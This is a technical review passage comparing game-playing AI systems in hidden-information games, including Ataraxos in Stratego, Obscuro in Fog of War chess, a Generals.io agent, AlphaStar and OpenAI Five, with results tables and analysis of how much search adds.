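Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and led the rankings for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer received $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again. According to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this a large handicap for the program.

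Counting draws as half a win, Ataraxos scored 85 percent, with a standard error of about 6 points if the games were independent. It also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the 2025 world championship. Its results against older programs are less informative. It won 97 to 99 percent of its games against each of five such programs, and DeepNash had similar results against the programs it played.

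Both matches tested the complete program. To measure what search added, Sokota and colleagues rated the move network alone and with searches of different sizes.

| Depth of rollouts (moves) | Number of rollouts | Seconds per move | Elo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 0.004 | 2095 (2091–2100) |
| 10 | 200 | 0.26 | 2169 (2153–2186) |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 2189 (2165–2215) |
| 40 | 200 | 0.50 | 2189 (2164–2216) |
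| 40 | 1,000 | 1.26 | 2218 (2177–2266) |

The full search added 123 points, equivalent to scoring about 67 percent against the network alone. The smallest search added 74 points in about a fifth of the time. Search clearly helps, but the intervals for the four searches overlap, so the benefit of greater depth or more rollouts is less certain.

A score of 85 percent corresponds to a lead of about 300 rating points. Without the 123 points from search, the lead would be about 180, so the network alone might still have scored 74 percent against Niemeijer. This is a rough calculation from only 20 games, and Sokota and colleagues warn that the randomness of good Stratego play can compress differences in rating. Still, it suggests that training alone had produced a program stronger than the best human player.

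A good part of the gain from search came from the belief network. When the team replaced the network's predictions with beliefs that assume random play, the rating fell from 2218 to 2148, although the intervals for the two ratings overlap slightly.

More computation strengthens this search only up to a point, because additional rollouts make its single update more accurate but do not add a second one. Sokota and colleagues suggest that ideas from Zhang and Sandholm's work on Fog of War chess might remove this limit.

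### Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and dou dizhu

The team applied the same design to three other games, training separate networks for each. In Barrage Stratego, each player has only eight pieces. The move network first played without search because the belief network was not ready when the matches began. It played 50 games against each of three two-time world champions, beating Axel Hangg by 29 wins to 17, Sébastien Crot by 36 to 12 and Niemeijer by 26 to 21, with a few draws in each series.

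Niemeijer then played 50 games against the version with search, winning 14 and losing 31. Counting draws as half a win, the program's score against him rose from 55 to 67 percent. The standard error of that difference is about 9 points, so these matches alone do not establish that search helped. But Niemeijer had an advantage in the second match, because he had already played 50 games against a very similar program.

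Hanabi is a cooperative game, so the proof about small steps applies to it more directly. Players see their teammates' cards but not their own, and they give each other limited hints to build five stacks in the right order. A perfect score is 25. Earlier search programs for the two-player game tracked every hand consistent with the public information. The best of them averaged 24.61 and 24.62 and took between three and eight minutes per move when both players searched. The mirror descent search of 2023 scored 24.62 in two seconds per move. In a version with seven cards per hand, where there are too many possibilities to list, it scored 24.28, and the best other method scored 24.18.

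Ataraxos, with newly trained networks, gained most from search in the largest groups.

| Players | Average score, no search | Average score, all search | Perfect games, no search | Perfect games, all search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.45 | 24.65 | 70% | 78% |
| 3 | 24.61 | 24.86 | 78% | 90% |
| 4 | 24.47 | 24.85 | 69% | 88% |
| 5 | 23.49 | 24.41 | 27% | 58% |

Each additional player who searched raised the score. With five players, having just one of them search increased the share of perfect games from 27 to 39 percent. In the two-player game, the network alone scored lower than earlier programs that used search, and it beat them only when it also searched during play.

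Dou dizhu, a popular Chinese card game, sets one player, the landlord, against two peasants who cooperate without seeing each other's cards. Without search, Ataraxos's network beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by an average of 0.152 points when each program played both roles equally often. Search raised the margin to 0.199, and in direct games the full program beat the network alone by 0.107 ± 0.012. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search is especially useful for coordinating the peasants. Against the network alone, search added 0.120 points for the peasants and 0.095 for the landlord, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.037, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

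## Obscuro and the Generals.io agent: one stage without the other

Ataraxos both trains in advance and searches during play. Two other programs beat the leading players of their games, each without one of these stages. Obscuro, which Zhang and Sandholm designed for Fog of War chess, has no blueprint and works out every move during play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, by Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), describes an agent for an online strategy game that takes every move directly from a trained network, without searching.

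### A turn of Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess uses the pieces and moves of ordinary chess, but each player sees only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to. Players are not told when they are in check, and the game is won by capturing the king, so a player can lose by leaving their king open to a piece they cannot see.

Obscuro keeps a complete list of the positions that fit everything it has seen. In test games the list had about 17,000 entries on average, and it rarely exceeds a million, so it fits in memory. It is still too long to search from every entry. On each turn, Obscuro therefore works from a sample:

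1. It keeps the part of its previous search tree that still matters. If the tree contains fewer than 256 of the possible positions, it adds others from the list at random, and assumes that the opponent can see the whole board in those.
2. It solves this subgame with a recent variant of CFR+. As in re-solving, the solver offers the opponent values from the previous search.
3. While the solver runs, other processor threads add new moves to the tree. This is a form of growing-tree CFR in which only one player at a time explores, so the tree doesn't grow in places that neither player would choose to reach.
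4. When time runs out, it picks a move from the solver's latest strategy.

With five seconds per move, the tree grows to about a million nodes and extends more than five moves ahead for each side.

The last step must be partly random. An opponent who could predict Obscuro's moves would always know where its pieces were, while Obscuro still could not see all of the opponent's. A common opening trap shows how randomizing helps. If White starts by moving the pawn in front of the queen's bishop two squares, and Black answers by moving the queen's pawn two squares, White can attack either Black's pawn or, with the queen, the exposed king. Black cannot see which and has no move that guards against both. Obscuro as Black therefore occasionally loses its king on the third move, and Zhang and Sandholm think this is probably part of good play.

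Too much randomness is harmful, however, because the solver's latest strategy fluctuates and may give some probability to poor moves. Obscuro therefore chooses among at most three moves. It considers an alternative to the most probable move only if the solver used that alternative throughout the second half of the thinking time. If the strategy seems to give the opponent a better result than the previous search indicated, Obscuro plays the most probable move. With these limits, it scored 70.2 percent in 1,000 games against a version without them.

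### Which positions the search ignores

Suppose the pieces are in position A, but Obscuro's observations also fit position B. If the position were B, the opponent's observations would also fit C. If it were C, Obscuro's would also fit D, and so on. Poker programs include the whole chain of positions in their subgames, because good play in one position can depend on play in the next.

In Fog of War chess the chains are long. Zhang and Sandholm give two positions, each reached after only two moves by each side, for which the shortest connecting chain has nine links. Such chains can also contain an enormous number of positions. If all sixteen pawns block each other in the middle of the board, each player can arrange the pieces behind them in about two billion ways, giving about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> combinations in total.

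Obscuro keeps the positions it considers possible and those that the opponent might consider possible in any of them, and drops the rest. This is enough for bluffing. In one game against itself, Obscuro captured a defended piece or pawn with an unprotected bishop. Black could not see whether White's queen was protecting the bishop, so it could not recapture without risking a queen.

The method lacks the guarantee that safe search gives in poker. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) introduced the method and showed how it can go wrong. In the paper's example, one player secretly receives a number, here from 1 to 100. Both players then choose heads or tails, and the opponent wins if the choices match. The number does not affect who wins. Suppose the first player's blueprint chooses heads 52 percent of the time whatever the number is. Even a perfect opponent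 gains little from this small mistake.

The 2021 method searches only for the number that came up, say 37, and holds the player's strategy for the other 99 fixed. It finds that the player chooses heads too often overall. Choosing tails every time with 37 would lower the overall rate of heads only to about 51.5 percent, so the method chooses tails every time. But it would do the same for any other number, so the player now always chooses tails and loses every time to an opponent who also chooses tails.

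Obscuro's version recomputes the player's strategy across the positions it keeps, which would fix the problem in this example. In 1,000 games it scored 58.0 percent against a version that held part of the strategy fixed. It still has no guarantee, because the positions it drops may affect the best move.

The 2021 method lowered exploitability in nine small games that Zhang and Sandholm tried, which were versions of poker, Goofspiel, Liar's Dice and Hex, though by only 1 to 8 percent in Leduc poker. It raised exploitability only in another game, which was designed to cause trouble. Nobody has published a similar measurement for Obscuro. The usual guarantee, which compares a program with its blueprint, would also mean less for Obscuro than for a poker program, because Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game.

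### Obscuro's results

In August 2024, Obscuro won 16 and lost 4 of its 20 games against the top-ranked player on Chess.com's Fog of War list. They played ten games a day for two days, so the human could study the first ten overnight. The 95 percent confidence interval for Obscuro's 80 percent score is roughly 56 to 94 percent, so it was very probably the stronger player, but by an uncertain margin. It ran on a six-core desktop computer. It also won 97 of 100 games against a range of lower-rated players.

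Obscuro scored 85.1 percent over 1,000 games against Zhang and Sandholm's 2021 program, the previous best. That program had lost 9–1 to the top-rated player at the time.

Zhang and Sandholm then played versions of Obscuro with different time limits against each other, 10,000 games per pair.

| Seconds per move | Score against the version with half the time |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 56.4% |
| 1/4 | 56.5% |
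| 1/2 | 56.7% |
| 1 | 54.0% |
| 2 | 53.7% |
| 4 | 52.3% |
| 8 | 52.4% |
| 16 | 52.3% |

The early doublings of time add about 45 Elo points each and the last three about 16. If the gains add up, multiplying the time by 256 improved Obscuro by roughly 240 points.

### The preparation that Obscuro borrowed

Obscuro has no blueprint, but its leaf values come from Stockfish 14, whose neural network other people had already trained on ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm therefore go too far when they call Obscuro "completely based on real-time search" and say that its success demonstrates the power of search alone.

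Zhang and Sandholm measured how much the borrowed network matters by replacing it with a simple formula that counts only the material on each side and the number of squares each player can see. The version with the formula scored about 18 percent against the full program. That is a gap of about 260 Elo points, slightly more than the gain from 256 times as much thinking time. The comparison is rough, because the tests used different time limits and Elo differences do not add up exactly, but the network clearly added as much strength as a large increase in search would.

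Better search could still make up for a poor evaluation. The version with the simple formula scored 55.0 percent against the 2021 program, which also used Stockfish.

It is a little surprising that Stockfish's values work at all, because they are calculated as if both players see the board, and they stay fixed however the players reached the position. Fixed leaf values cause a search to return "always play Rock" in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In 2021, Zhang and Sandholm argued that the problem is minor in fog of war chess because a position's value depends mostly on material, which both players know. They also expected deeper search to help, since it gives the players more chances to respond to each other before the fixed values apply. Their proposals for harder games include continuation strategies and an evaluation network trained on the game itself, which would give the program a preparation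 stage of its own.

### The Generals.io agent

In Generals.io, two players expand across a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each begins with one base, called a general, and sends out armies to occupy more cells, which produce more troops. A player wins by capturing the enemy general. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, but a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Both players move at the same time, twice a second.

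The agent's network has about 15 million parameters. Its input includes the visible board, a record of what the player saw earlier and the opponent's recent scoreboard totals. It outputs a probability for every possible move. Straka and colleagues describe only one evaluation of the network per turn during play, with no search tree, rollouts or solver. On a laptop without a GPU, the evaluation took 32 milliseconds of the half second available.

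Two of the Generals.io agent's designers, Viliam Lisý and Martin Schmid, had worked on DeepStack, which solved a new subgame at every decision. For this agent they used ordinary policy gradient self-play, without human games. The agent played only against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. The final training run took seven days on four H200 GPUs.

A network that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general, so at first it has nothing to learn from. The team therefore started with the generals two to six steps apart and increased the distance each time the agent could reliably beat a random player.

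Straka and colleagues tested several parts of this recipe separately:

- **Averaging the weights.** The deployed network is a moving average over roughly the last thousand training rounds. After the first few thousand rounds, it was 65 Elo points stronger on average than the latest network, and still 32 points stronger near the end. CFR relies on averaging too, but averaging a network's weights is a different operation and has no comparable proof.
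- **Skipping uninformative moves.** The agent learned only from the quarter of moves whose results differed most from its predictions. After 24 hours on one GPU, runs that skipped some moves were 150 to 250 points ahead of runs that used them all. They learned about as much per game but got through more games. One of the five runs that kept only a quarter still finished below every run that kept everything.
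- **Rewarding land and army.** An extra reward for these gave a lead of about 150 points after 24 hours, which shrank to about 90 after 48. The final agent did without it.

The agent's network seems to have developed something similar to the table of beliefs in Pluribus, although the agent has no such table. One of its attention heads, which weight different parts of the input, tends to focus on where the enemy general is likely to be. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, the head focused on the correct three-by-three block of cells in 32 percent of turns, compared with 1.6 percent for a random guess. Straka and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the head influences the agent's moves.

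From April to June 2026, the team ran one fixed version of the agent on the game's public ladder. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games and came first in all ten weekly rankings. Against people rated 100 or above, the strongest group, it won 70 percent of 158 games.

The agent beat Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, including a few games played later. It beat shimatetsu, the other highest-rated human, by 32 to 18. The 95 percent lower bound on its win rate against shimatetsu is 51 percent.

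Straka and colleagues do not report measuring the agent's exploitability. The series against Mithraaaa is some evidence that the agent has no obvious weakness, because a very strong player had 256 games to find one and the agent never changed. An opponent trained to beat the agent would be a much harder test.

### AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

Two well-known programs played complex video games without search in 2019. One was DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time with a limited view of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues say that their approach avoids the difficulties search has with imperfect models of the game.

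AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games and then trained for 44 days in a league of programs. Some of these programs, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then learned to defend themselves. In a smaller experiment, adding exploiters raised the main agents' internal rating from 1540 to 1824. The final agents placed above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

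AlphaStar played those games anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not directly show how well it would resist opponents who could study it. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters each trained towards a particular goal were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, so AlphaStar's exploiters may have missed some weaknesses.

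There is better evidence about OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that chose an action for each of its five characters about seven times a second. After ten months of training, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none in a version of the game limited to 17 of the 117 characters.

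OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days to see whether anyone could exploit it consistently. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games, and 29 teams won the other 42. Excluding the 3,140 wins in games that people abandoned, it won 99.0 percent.

Berner and colleagues trained a new version of OpenAI Five from scratch for two months, using the final settings, and it won more than 98 percent of its games against the original. An equilibrium strategy would win at least half its games against any opponent, averaged over both sides of the map. The original was therefore highly exploitable in the game-theoretic sense, even though almost no human team could beat it.

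### What each game makes possible

Obscuro can manage without a blueprint partly because players in Fog of War chess usually find hidden pieces again within a few moves, which keeps the list of possible positions manageable. In Stratego, a piece's rank can stay secret for most of the game, and the list would not fit in memory. Obscuro also benefits from the very strong evaluation that already existed for ordinary chess, a closely related game without hidden information. Few games have such a relative, and Zhang and Sandholm accept that their techniques will not carry over directly to games without these advantages.

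The video games make search difficult in other ways. AlphaStar had about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step and OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000, and both had to act within a fraction of a second. But both could play enormous numbers of practice games, so they could learn their strategies in advance instead of searching during play.

Generals.io is a less clear case. A player has at most a few thousand moves to choose from each turn, and Straka and colleagues built a simulator that can play about 40 million turns a second on one GPU, so the network would limit the speed of a search. The agent's laptop had time for about 15 more network evaluations per turn, while Ataraxos's search needs tens of thousands. Faster hardware would allow many more than 15, so a search that samples the hidden armies, as Ataraxos samples hidden pieces, looks possible, though nobody has reported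 trying it. Search might improve the agent even though it won without any. Ataraxos's network was probably strong enough to beat the best Stratego player without search, and adding search still improved it.
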